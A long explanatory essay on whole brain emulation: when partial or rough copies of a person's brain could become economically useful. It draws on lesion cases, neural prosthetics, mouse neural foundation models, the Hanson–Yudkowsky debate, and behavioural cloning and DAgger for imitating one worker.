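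Grace accepted the continuum but still expected a jump along much of it. She changed her analogy to a room with many locked boxes of nanotechnology, where people get the whole technology once they have opened enough boxes and understood enough of the rest. She admitted that she could think of nothing else that people try to copy in this way, so her analogy has no historical case behind it.

The experiments on small animals partly support both views. The fly model reproduced feeding although nobody had worked out how a fly decides to eat. But Eon's engineers had to link the model to its virtual body by hand, and nobody can yet copy the update rules without first working out what they are. *Superintelligence 18*, from a later week of the same reading group, leaves open whether the first emulation will copy low-level biology with little understanding or rely heavily on advanced neuroscience.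 The more the first emulation relies on neuroscience, the more chances there are to sell something before it is finished.

### A toy model

How sharp the threshold is depends on how many things have to go right together. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the handler's job needs 20 subsystems of the brain, such as those for reading, remembering past claims and staying on task. Each subsystem works in the emulation with probability q, independently of the others. If the job needs all 20, the probability that she can do it is

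P = q²⁰

If she can do the job with any two subsystems broken, the probability is higher. If a buyer can use each subsystem by itself, the expected value of the set is proportional to q.

| Probability that each subsystem works | Job needs all 20 | Job needs any 18 | Subsystems used separately: share of full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 99.9% | 99% |

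When a job needs all 20 subsystems, improving each from 90% to 99% makes success almost seven times as likely. When buyers can use the subsystems separately, the same improvement raises their value by only 10%, because they already had most of that value at 90%. The Human Genome Project was closer to the second case. A commenter in Grace's reading group recalled that it sequenced the largest share of the genome in its final year, but biologists could study genes in the finished part without waiting for the rest.

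The threshold also depends on the number of subsystems. With 200 of them, 99% reliability in each gives only a 13% chance that they all work, and the project would need 99.9% to get back to 82%. Nobody knows the right number for a brain, or whether "subsystem" is the right unit.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If the stains miss one protein that every part of the brain uses, all 20 subsystems may fail together. If they always failed together, an emulation with q at 0.90 would have a 90% chance of working rather than 12%. But a failed emulation would contain no working subsystems to sell.

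### Brains with parts missing

Some people manage well with large parts of the brain missing. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who was born without one. She had learned to walk and talk late, was unsteady on her feet and slurred her speech slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. In 2019, Kliemann and colleagues scanned the brains of six adults who had lost a hemisphere to surgery in childhood. The remaining hemisphere was organised into the usual networks, with stronger connections between them than normal, and all six adults could hold ordinary conversations.

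These cases count against the version of the model in which every part has to work. But they don't show that a brain is a set of separate tools, because some small parts are indispensable. Damage to a few cubic centimetres of the upper brainstem can leave a person in a permanent coma even if the rest of the brain is intact. An emulation would need the circuits that keep it awake, though not the ones that control breathing.

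Henry Molaison's case is closer to the claims handler's. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. The brain needs this structure to form new memories. Molaison kept his intelligence, his language and most of his older memories. He could learn a new movement with practice but could not remember having practised it. He later had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and the psychologists who studied him found that he could not describe the job or where he did it.

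An emulation without working update rules would be at least as limited, since it could not learn new movements either. It might price a simple claim from a single page if the insurer restarted it from the same saved state for every file. It could not follow a disputed claim over several weeks unless someone gave it complete notes each time. So an unfinished emulation of the handler might do some of her work, but only the simplest part, which the insurer has the most other ways to get done.

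Injuries are an imperfect guide for another reason. The woman without a cerebellum and the six adults without a hemisphere grew up that way, so their brains had years to adapt through the slow changes that modellers understand least. An unfinished emulation would also probably have small errors everywhere, rather than one part cleanly missing.

Drugs are a better comparison for errors of that sort, because they alter signals throughout the brain and leave the wiring alone. A claims handler who has had a few drinks is slower and more careless but can still do some work, while a general anaesthetic stops her from doing any. If errors in an emulation behave like drugs, its performance would fall gradually at first as errors increased, and then collapse. This is less abrupt than in Yudkowsky's phone number analogy, but the emulation would still need a long period of research before it was any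 use.

### Models that replace part of a living brain

Researchers have also built working models of brain parts and connected them to living brains. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues reported a trial of a memory prosthesis in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. For each patient, they fitted a model that used the firing of neurons in one region of the hippocampus to predict the firing in the region it feeds. While the patient memorised images, the device stimulated the second region with the predicted pattern. Memory improved by about 35% in tests after both a short and a longer delay.

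A 2024 follow-up tried the harder task of strengthening memory for particular kinds of image. Performance changed noticeably in about 22% of the combinations of patient and image type, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. The prosthesis evidently affects memory, but not yet reliably. It also assists a hippocampus that still works rather than replacing one.

Hogri and colleagues came closer to replacement in 2015, though with a much simpler function. They built a chip that contained rules for how synapses change in a small circuit of the cerebellum, and connected it to the cerebellum's input and output pathways in anaesthetised rats. The chip learned to trigger a blink at the right moment after a warning signal, as a healthy cerebellum would. Nirenberg and Pandarinath showed in 2012 that a model of the retina could convert images into the pulses that a healthy eye sends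 to the brain. Blind mice that received these pulses could follow a moving pattern.

These devices fit the version of the toy model in which parts have value by themselves. A better retina model gives a blind patient better sight, even before the rest of the brain has been emulated. But each device works because a living brain supplies everything else. A memory prosthesis is useful to a patient who can already see the images, care about them and report what she remembers.

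Because the scan destroys the handler's brain, the insurer would have to connect an emulated hippocampus to other software or to another employee. A colleague could take over whatever an unfinished emulation did badly, as people often do with other machines. This would pay only if the emulated part did something that ordinary software can't do more cheaply. A model of the handler's visual cortex might recognise hail damage in a photograph, but an insurer can train an image classifier to do that without scanning anyone's brain.

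The memory prosthesis also falls short of a partial emulation because Hampson's models reproduced the relation between recorded inputs and outputs without a map of the cells in between. They imitated a piece of the hippocampus, by the definitions used for the claims handler. The cerebellar chip is closer to an emulation because its rules follow the biology, but it modelled a generic circuit rather than a particular rat's.

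### Three grades of copy

The threshold also depends on how good the copy has to be. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of emulation. A *high-fidelity emulation* has all the knowledge, skills and values of the person it copies. A *distorted emulation* has some significantly inhuman dispositions but can do mostly the same intellectual work. A *generic emulation* is something like an infant, without an adult's memories and skills but able to learn most of what a normal person can. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which summarises the chapter, describes the less faithful copies as humanlike without being copies of specific people, or humanlike only in some of the tasks they can do.

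A high-fidelity emulation of the handler could start work on its first morning, because it would know the insurer's policies and recognise the lawyers' names. It is also the hardest kind to make, because the scan and the model have to preserve what is particular to her.

A distorted emulation might be employable sooner. The insurer would probably not mind if it had lost her sense of humour or her interest in food, but would object strongly if it had stopped caring whether claimants were telling the truth. Nobody could easily tell these cases apart in advance. Hanson considers a project successful if it produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and a model with nearly perfect memory and reasoning can still fail that test. In his 1994 article, he expected most models that were not quite good enough to fail in this way.

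A generic emulation could not hold any job at first, because it would have to grow up. Growing up requires good update rules, which a high-fidelity emulation could run without for a few minutes at a time. At a tenth of human speed, a 20-year childhood and education would take 200 years. A project would have to raise an emulation only once before making copies, but it would still need faster computers.

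If the pooled model that Schons expects to come first has nobody's memories, it will resemble Bostrom's generic emulation. The first human emulation could then be a major scientific achievement but have no marketable skills. The insurer would value a slightly distorted copy of the handler far more than a generic emulation comparable to a perfectly healthy infant, so its ranking of emulations would differ from a ranking by fidelity.

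### The technology that arrives last

An emulation can compete for work only once it functions and costs less to run than the person it would replace. Hanson wrote in a 2008 essay that an emulation costing more than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, would have little direct value, but that exclusive rights to one costing less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. The time between meeting the first condition and the second depends on whether scanning, modelling or cheap computing comes last, and Bostrom points out that the same order determines how much warning people get.

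If computing power is the last necessary technology to be ready, emulated animals will give plenty of warning, and the first human emulation will be slow and very expensive. In a guest essay in the same volume, the economist James Miller imagines a group spending $300 million to rent computers for a thousand hours to prove that an emulation works. The emulation might take ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. Years before it happened, everyone would then expect computers to get cheaper and emulations to transform the economy. Miller doubts that those years would be peaceful, because governments might spend trillions racing to be first.

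If scanning comes last, the models already work, computers may already be cheap, and the only thing missing is a machine that can image a human brain at an acceptable price. Yudkowsky worries that one laboratory might finish such a scanner a year before its rivals and gain a large lead. Hanson finds this case less threatening because people could see the price of a scan falling and predict when it would be affordable, and because he expects a large consortium to share the cost.

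Emulation would be most disruptive if modelling were the last technology to arrive, because nobody can predict when someone will solve a scientific problem. Scans of human brains might be stored for years while computers became cheaper. Then a team might find the missing rule for how synapses change and be able to run thousands of copies of a skilled worker within weeks. Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that this would be an even worse "last-mile problem" than a late scanner.

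Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI who also contributed to the volume, explains why cheap computers would make the jump larger as well as more sudden. Let s be the total number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, h the amount of hardware a project has, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers it can run on one unit of hardware. Once emulations can do the research themselves,

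ds/dt = h · e(s)

Each improvement raises e, which lets the project run more researchers, who make further improvements. With little hardware, the gains may run out before the work speeds up much. With ten times as much, the work starts ten times as fast and may keep accelerating. Hanson objects that a group that leads in making emulations won't necessarily lead in making them cheaper, since other groups with money can invest in research too. His objection is more about who would benefit than about how fast the whole field would move.

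The animal stages would provide some warning even if modelling came last. A team that solved modelling would probably do so first in a fish or a mouse, because it could check the answer there. If an emulated mouse learned as the original would have, investors and governments would know that only scale remained. On Schons's schedule, they would have roughly ten years to prepare, or less if human scans already existed.

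A simple calculation shows roughly how far apart the two thresholds are now. The Fudan simulation of 86 billion simple neurons needed about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. Assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour, an hour of brain time costs about $3.4 million. Miller's guess of $300 million for a thousand hours at a tenth of human speed works out to $3 million per hour of brain time. The median worker in the claims handler's group of occupations earns about $37.50 an hour. If a perfect model of her brain existed today and needed as much computing as the Fudan simulation, running it would cost about 90,000 times that wage.

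Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. By 2048, around the time of Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, an hour of brain time would cost about $1,600. The emulation would work but be more than 40 times too expensive, and the insurer would have to wait for better software or cheaper computers. Hanson thinks projects could quickly cut costs by several orders of magnitude by simplifying the model. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do so without understanding how it works. If biology delayed the first emulation by another 20 years, the cost would fall to about $1.60 an hour without any simplification, and the insurer could afford the emulation as soon as it worked.

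## What else could be made from partial brain data

Researchers will have detailed wiring maps, recordings of living neurons and models of single brain regions long before an emulation costs less than a worker's salary. An AI developer could use these to work out how brains learn, then build a machine that learns the same way without copying anyone's memories. A company could also train a rough copy of one worker on recordings of her brain and records of her work, without modelling her cells. Either product might reach the insurer before an emulation of the claims handler does, and might do enough of her job to leave little demand for the emulation.

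### Why understanding might come first

Eth (2017) describes brain-like AI as a third main route to artificial general intelligence, besides emulation and algorithms that programmers invent themselves. Its designers study the human brain and borrow some key features of its architecture.

Brain-like AI requires less knowledge of neuroscience than emulation does. Suppose researchers understand how the cortex learns but not how the brain decides what is worth wanting. An AI developer could write an ordinary program for the missing part, but a team emulating the claims handler would have to find out how her brain does it. The developer also doesn't need to scan anybody. So if researchers have to understand the brain's algorithms before they can copy a brain, they will probably be able to build brain-like AI first.

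In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that emulating a brain does require understanding how it works. Without that understanding, he says, an emulation's source code would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties of each neuron and the type of each connection. He doubts that anyone could get this unreadable version to work. If somebody did understand the brain, the code would look more like a complicated machine-learning program, with readable names such as "value function" for its parts, and a huge table of numbers from the scan would supply one person's experiences, beliefs and desires. Both versions start with a connectome, and Byrnes thinks getting one is the slow and expensive step.

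One of his examples is the release of milk. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. This pattern is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of single neurons, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model should do. In the computer model that finally worked, published in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

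Taste aversion is another example. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or several days later. Two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex seem to explain this. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one fades after about three hours, the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input could measure them carefully and still get results that made no sense.

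Byrnes's main point is that when a simulation disagrees with the data, researchers won't know how to fix it unless they know what the circuit is for. If they do know, they can ask whether a missing protein would matter to it. He also questions the assumption that cells come in a few simple kinds and only the circuits are complicated. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites. There may be about as many odd components to measure as there are circuits to understand. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand circuits, because about 20,000 genes have to specify the brain along with the rest of the body.

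Someone who understood the algorithms could also rewrite the learning rules to suit ordinary chips instead of simulating every cell, and so avoid most of the computing cost that makes an early emulation unaffordable. Byrnes expects that if the research became public, emulations would have competitors within a couple of years. He would prefer an unreadable file that could only run one person, who was kind and clever, because people who understood the file could change it. They might give the person ten times as much cortex, or replace her drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

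### What a partial emulation gives away

The 2026 essay that opposes emulation research extends this argument from knowledge to tools. It counts even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation. Some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record and model than others, so a project will collect the pieces one at a time and may well stall before it has them all. AI developers, who already have the staff and the computers, would then be best placed to use whatever the project had found.

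The essay considers two ways around this. A project could keep everything secret until the emulation worked, but the work would take many years and people change jobs. The project could also refuse to study the parts and copy only whole brains. But a team that can copy a brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and it would have to test its methods on small pieces anyway.

A project might also use machine learning to fill the gaps in its model, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole performs well. According to the essay, it is much easier to find parts that work than parts that work as the handler's own did. The model would become more capable without becoming much more like her. It could behave like her for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge from her, because it would learn from events by rules that are not human.

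According to the essay, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants data that will help to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The early stages of emulation may therefore attract a lot of money from people who do not intend to finish one, which partly answers the question of whether those stages can pay.

Byrnes agrees with the essay about emulation projects in general but makes an exception for mapping. He thinks AI developers would gain little from a wiring map of the cortex, because it mostly records what an animal has learned and contains little information about how it learns. If he is right, scanning would help them much less than modelling would. Eckersley and Sandberg (*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, 2014) also conclude that the risk depends on the order of the research. They think it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands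 them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, though they call this prediction weak and dependent on the scenario.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson takes the other side in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes. He argues that the brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and that evolution made it do this reliably. He therefore expects the few physical quantities that carry signals to be well insulated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already work, he says, because engineers could separate the signals from the rest. In his view, once researchers can model how each kind of cell handles signals, they can model a whole brain at a proportionally larger cost.

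Artificial ears and eyes are weaker evidence than they seem because, as with the memory prosthesis, a living brain does the rest of the processing. The fly model is better evidence for Hanson, since it reproduced feeding from wiring and simple spikes. But feeding is a fast response, while the neurons that link a taste to sickness hours later depend on slow chemistry, as do the update rules. The insulation Hanson describes may therefore hold only for signals that last milliseconds, and not for changes that last hours.

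Hanson also doubts that a working emulation would teach AI developers much. In a later defence of the book, he compares studying an emulated brain to reading tangled machine code written by someone else, and doubts that this could double the speed of AI research relative to other kinds of innovation. He thought that conventional AI, at past rates of progress, would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical area. Three centuries is about 20 doublings of today's economy, so if emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An emulation economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. But a typical emulation would run fast enough to experience at least ten centuries in that time, which Hanson considers long enough to be an age.

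The comparison with machine code overlooks that an emulation would be much easier to experiment on than a brain. A researcher could switch off any neuron, rerun the same minute and see what changed. Schons considers this the special advantage of emulation models, which are as easy to manipulate as software but keep the realism of biology. Hanson allows for some gain from such experiments. The size of that gain depends on how tangled the brain is, which nobody knows yet.

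### AI that owes little to brain scans

General AI has developed by a route that neither side gave much weight. Today's models learned from text, images and practice on tasks, with almost no contribution from brain scans. The essay against emulation research concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out.

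This weakens Hanson's forecast the most. Even if he is right that copying needs little understanding and that emulations teach little, his order of events would still be wrong, because his long age of emulations depended on other AI taking centuries to develop.

If developers can build powerful AI without brain data, a leak of brain data can only bring it forward slightly, which makes the argument against emulation research less important. The memo on emulation and the AI transition roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would speed up general AI by about a day. Byrnes had reason to expect a larger effect. He wrote in 2023 that he did not think language models would lead to general intelligence. If he was right, the brain's algorithms might supply what the models lacked. His position has become harder to defend as the models have improved.

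The claim that understanding comes before copying still holds, but a general AI might do the understanding. A sufficiently good AI scientist could work out the brain's algorithms much faster than people can. In that case, an AI capable of reverse-engineering a brain would exist before the emulation did, and it could presumably also do ordinary work such as settling insurance claims.

For the insurer, brain-like AI would be another kind of general AI. It might learn the job from fewer examples than other models need, if the brain's way of learning is better, but it would contain nothing from the handler.

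### The footballer and the father

A rough copy would keep something of the individual. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) imagines how a company might make and sell one. Nasim Golestani, a computer scientist, runs a virtual-reality gaming business in Tehran in the late 2020s and wants more lifelike characters. She begins with a public map of the human brain, which American researchers built from scans of thousands of organ donors. Then she scans the brain of the captain of Iran's football team with MRI while he replays matches in his head. Fans can soon play against a virtual copy of him, and the game is a huge success.

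Martin, a journalist dying of cancer, then asks her for a copy of himself that can keep his young son company in the game. Nasim scans him while she shows him pictures and prompts his memories. Martin tests the copy by entering the game disguised as his son. The copy overreacts to something the supposed child does, and Martin is upset. After his death, Nasim decides that it was wrong to create an "abridged, mutilated person" as soon as technology allowed it.

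A real MRI scanner could not capture nearly enough detail to make either of the novel's copies, but Egan's two cases are still useful to compare. The footballer's copy has to do one thing for the length of a match, and nobody is harmed if it makes a pass he would not have made. The father's copy has to respond to anything a child might say, for years, and one bad reaction can do harm. The claims handler's job includes both kinds of work. Pricing a dented car is more like the footballer's task, while talking to a family whose house has burned down is more like the father's.

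### Models trained on a mouse's neurons

Nasim starts with what brains have in common and uses a limited amount of data to adapt it to one person. Neuroscientists now do something similar with mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed films to 14 mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual areas of their brains. They then trained a neural network to predict how each neuron would respond to a film it wasn't trained on.

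The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out what it can see, and another uses its running and pupil size to account for how alert it is. A large core turns the film into visual features. A final stage, the readout, combines these features differently for each neuron. Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the other three parts.

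They scored the predictions with a normalised correlation:

CC_norm = r / r_max

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, and r_max is an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, given that neurons respond a little differently each time. With the shared core, the researchers needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse to get a typical score above 0.65 for every mouse, compared with more than 60 minutes without it. The core also helped predict responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other images unlike the training films.

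The model was trained only on activity, not wiring, so by the definitions used for the claims handler it is an imitation of brain tissue rather than a partial emulation, although its makers call it a digital twin. Yet the values it learned for each neuron carry some anatomical information. Using only these values, Wang and colleagues could sort neurons into 11 types defined by shape with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing.

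This does not mean the model works like a mouse. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented the model with drifting patterns and compared its internal units with neurons in the retina and visual cortex of real mice. An early stage of the model contained a large group of units that responded strongly to everything, and the retina has no such neurons. A middle stage, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, looked most like the real cortex. The readout reached its accuracy by mixing a great many specialised features, which is not how the animal does it. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin".

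A successor, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), used far more data, training models on recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. One model can predict neural activity from a film, forecast it from activity a moment earlier, or infer from it how fast the mouse is running and where it is looking. It beat specialised models at nearly all of these tasks. More data kept improving the results, but making the model larger soon stopped helping. Models of the brain are still short of data, unlike language models, which have had so much text that their size has mattered most.

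That shortage will not end quickly. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), researchers' capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take nearly 30 years. Willeke and colleagues speculate that larger datasets might produce new abilities, as happened with language models, but so far they have found only steady improvement.

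The method is also far from usable on office workers. The mice in Wang's study carried a gene that makes active neurons glow, and they watched films with their heads fixed under a microscope that viewed their neurons through a window in the skull. The claims handler could wear an EEG cap, which picks up faint electrical signals through the scalp, or lie in an MRI scanner, but both blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a suggestion by Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey to adapt a standard "blueprint" brain to individuals with data such as EEG. Nasim's plan is similar, and nobody has shown how much of a person such a model would reproduce.

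### What brain signals add to behaviour

Each decision a person makes reveals very little information. Suppose the handler makes 20 decisions a day, 230 days a year, and chooses each time from ten options. Each choice carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so ten years of choices carry at most about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes. Her letters and notes would add a good deal more. But if 1,000 electrodes in her brain each supplied one useful bit per second, they would provide as much information as ten years of choices in about two and a half minutes.

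Most of those bits would be unrelated to insurance, reflecting instead the room, her lunch and her eye movements, and neighbouring electrodes would often record the same thing. But some would capture what the files leave out. If she refused a claim in March, her brain activity might show whether she was certain or nearly paid it, and which photograph made her suspicious. A model trained only on her choices has to infer all this from the final answer.

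Internal signals can also show where a model goes wrong. If a copy refuses a claim that she would have paid, engineers can't tell from her decision alone whether the copy misread the repair estimate or misjudged the claimant. With recordings from several brain regions, they could compare the copy with her at each step and correct the step that failed. This works only if the model's steps correspond to hers, and Bertram and colleagues show that accurate predictions don't guarantee that.

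### Low-fidelity uploads

One group at the Foresight Institute workshop wanted to use such data to avoid most of neuroscience. Their "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" project would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life, then train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse so that it behaved like the real one. A scan of the mouse's connectome would help check that the two were equivalent. As a final test, the researchers would give the two-year-old mouse new tasks and see whether the copy reacted the same way.

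In a reply to Byrnes, a member of the group writes that the group agreed with him that building a brain up from its cells is far too complicated, and concluded that nobody should try. The group reasoned that if a system's inputs and outputs are rich enough, they indirectly contain the structure that produced them, so a network trained on them can recover some of that structure. This is distillation with a brain as the larger model. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. Later copies could be made from a scan, recordings of behaviour or both.

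The group estimated that the project would cost about $10 million, which is hard to believe because the mouse connectome alone would cost hundreds of millions. The second network would be even more expensive, since it would have to be trained on many mice that had been filmed throughout their lives and had their brains fully scanned. The workshop's participants voted the project sixth of eight.

In a bolder talk at the same workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought the type of neural network behind language models could learn the brain's "structural language", and that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has finished scanning a mouse brain, and Schons's estimate for a human connectome, extrapolated from current prices, is a thousand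 times McIntyre's figure.

Another proposal from the workshop would test the basic idea with far fewer resources. Researchers would delete information from an artificial neural network, to mimic an imperfect brain scan, and then try to restore the network's abilities. Because they would know the original network exactly, they could measure how much information it can lose and still be restored. The plan called for two people and anywhere from one month to more than six. Failure would be a serious warning, though success would not prove that brains can tolerate as much loss.

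### Distilling an emulation

Distillation could also follow emulation instead of replacing it. Once a detailed emulation of the handler was running, engineers could record everything inside it, without electrodes or noise, and train a smaller model to imitate it. The memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that a detailed emulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. One well-known estimate for the brain's thinking is about 10¹⁵. If distillation closed the whole gap, it would cut the computation needed by a factor of 300 to 1,000. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it would take about 20 years for falling prices to match a thousandfold saving.

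According to the memo, the gap suggests such savings but does not guarantee them. They depend largely on whether the brain divides neatly into regions. If it does, engineers could replace one region at a time and check each replacement against the original's signals. They would get information far more slowly if they had to learn from the emulation's behaviour alone. Either way, distillation could begin only after someone had built the full emulation.

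### Seconds and months

The mouse models predict activity over very short periods. Willeke and colleagues trained theirs to fill in one second of activity at a time. A model that does well over a second, or even a minute, can still be useless as a copy of a person over half a year, and more of the same data may not fix that.

Part of the problem is that a year of recording contains few examples of slow changes. A model can learn what usually follows a given second from more than 31 million seconds of continuous recording. But it has at most 12 months from which to learn how a bad month changes the way the handler treats claimants, and perhaps only one of them was bad. Recordings from other people would show how people in general change, but not how she does.

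Her brain also changes while the researchers record it, so to stay accurate over months, the model has to reproduce how her brain learns as well as how it responds. A small error in how the model learns may not show on the first day, but by the hundredth the model has learned something slightly wrong from each of its experiences.

To test whether a copy stays faithful for six months, someone has to run it for six months of its own time and compare it with the original, who must have had much the same experiences. Distilling an emulation over such periods has the same difficulty, because producing the training data at ordinary speed would take months or years. According to the memo, it could also mean putting an emulated person through years of experience just to generate examples.

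An insurer could avoid the problem by restarting the copy for every file, as it could with an emulation that cannot learn. The copy would then only need to work well for a few minutes. But the essay against emulation research includes a guess that a human who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which the insurer can already rent. A rough copy of the handler would have to be enough of an improvement on the model to justify the recordings. She would have to agree to wear electrodes at her desk for months, while the company already has ten years of her files on its servers.

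## How a system learns to imitate one person at one job

A claims handler's files already contain most of what engineers need to begin training an imitation of her. The engineers would pair each situation with the action she took, choose a model trained on data from many people, adapt it to her using those pairs, and test it on claims they had left out of the training.

### From files to a copy

Engineers have to rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the decision, because the current file includes everything that arrived afterward. If they train a model to predict a claims handler's refusal in March and leave April's fraud report in the file, the model will learn to rely on a document that won't exist when it has to decide. They also have to settle what counts as an action. A payment of $4,200 is easy to record, but a phone call in which the handler talked a claimant out of a lawsuit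 may appear as a single line.

At 20 decisions a day, ten years of work yields about 46,000 pairs, far too few to teach a model English, car parts and insurance law. A model trained on many people already has that knowledge, so it only has to learn from her records how she differs from a typical handler.

The most thorough way to adapt the model is to continue training it on her decisions. Engineers can let this change the whole model, or they can freeze the shared part and train only a small set of numbers specific to her. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* to imitate 47,864 online chess players. Their shared model contains 32 learned adjustments, and each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that sets how strongly the adjustments apply. To add a new player, they fit those 256 numbers to about 100 games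 and leave the 15.7 million in the base network unchanged.

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and put examples of her past decisions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before each new file. This takes minutes to set up, but the prompt can hold only a limited number of cases, and the model may follow them loosely. With retrieval, a search program searches all 46,000 decisions for those most relevant to the new file and puts only those in the prompt. A decision she made yesterday is then available today without any training. If she has never handled anything similar, though, the search returns poor matches.

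The records held back for testing need to be chosen with care. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided each player's record by whole games, using 80% for training and the rest for checking and testing. They also set aside every game from the most recent month to see whether a model trained on earlier games still fitted the player. An insurer would hold back whole claims, including some recent ones, because two decisions on the same claim share most of their facts.

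### What training maximises

Behavioural cloning chooses the model that makes the person's recorded actions as probable as possible:

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here i counts the claims and t counts the decisions within each claim. The situation at decision t of claim i is sᵢₜ, and aᵢₜ is what the handler did. θ stands for all the numbers in the model that training can change, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation s. "Argmax" means the value of θ that makes the sum largest, and θ̂ is that value. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the same objective as minimising the sum of log(1/π).

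Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. An action the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1, while one it gave 0.01 adds about −4.6. If the handler refused seven out of ten claims that look alike, the model scores best by giving refusal a probability of 0.7. Training on many files can therefore recover some of the uncertainty that doesn't show in a single file. But it can't distinguish a handler who was unsure about all ten claims from one who was certain about each for reasons missing from the files.

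### How mistakes compound

The handler reached every situation in the sum herself. Once the copy is at work, its own actions affect which situations come next. Suppose it pays a builder's deposit that she would have held back, and the builder goes bankrupt. The file now contains a kind of dispute that she avoided for ten years. The copy has no examples of how to handle it, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the claim even further from anything in her records.

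*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from a copy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a copy that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over a task of T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes.

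A copy that is right 99.9% of the time can do this badly because ε is an average over the steps. If all the risk falls on the first step, one task in ten starts wrong, and if the copy never recovers, it gets all 100 steps of that task wrong. That gives an average of exactly 10 wrong steps per task. If the risk is the same at every step and a mistake still ruins everything after it, the average is about 5. About 90% of tasks then contain no mistakes and the others typically go wrong about halfway through, so an insurer that looked at a handful of finished claims might not notice a problem.

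The bound is much lower if mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the largest number of mistakes that one wrong action can add, counting itself, if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The bound then becomes uTε. If a wrong action leads to no further mistakes, u is 1 and the copy makes about 0.1 mistakes per 100-step task, a hundredth of the worst case. But for this bound to apply, the error rate of 0.001 has to hold in the situations that the copy reaches, and the handler's old files can't show whether it does.

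DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing examples:

1. Train a copy on the expert's records.
2. Let the copy work, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the records, train a new copy on everything, and repeat.

At step 3, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert in effect answers the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and supplies a better action if the answer is no. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, and it beat earlier approaches on both.

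DAgger needs the handler as well as her files. She would have to review practice claims that the copy had mishandled, so an insurer could not use the method to copy someone who had already left. In some versions, control of a machine keeps switching between the expert and the copy, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that this makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. The HG-DAgger variant lets the expert decide when to step in and when to hand control back. Office software could similarly have the copy draft each decision and let the handler overrule it.

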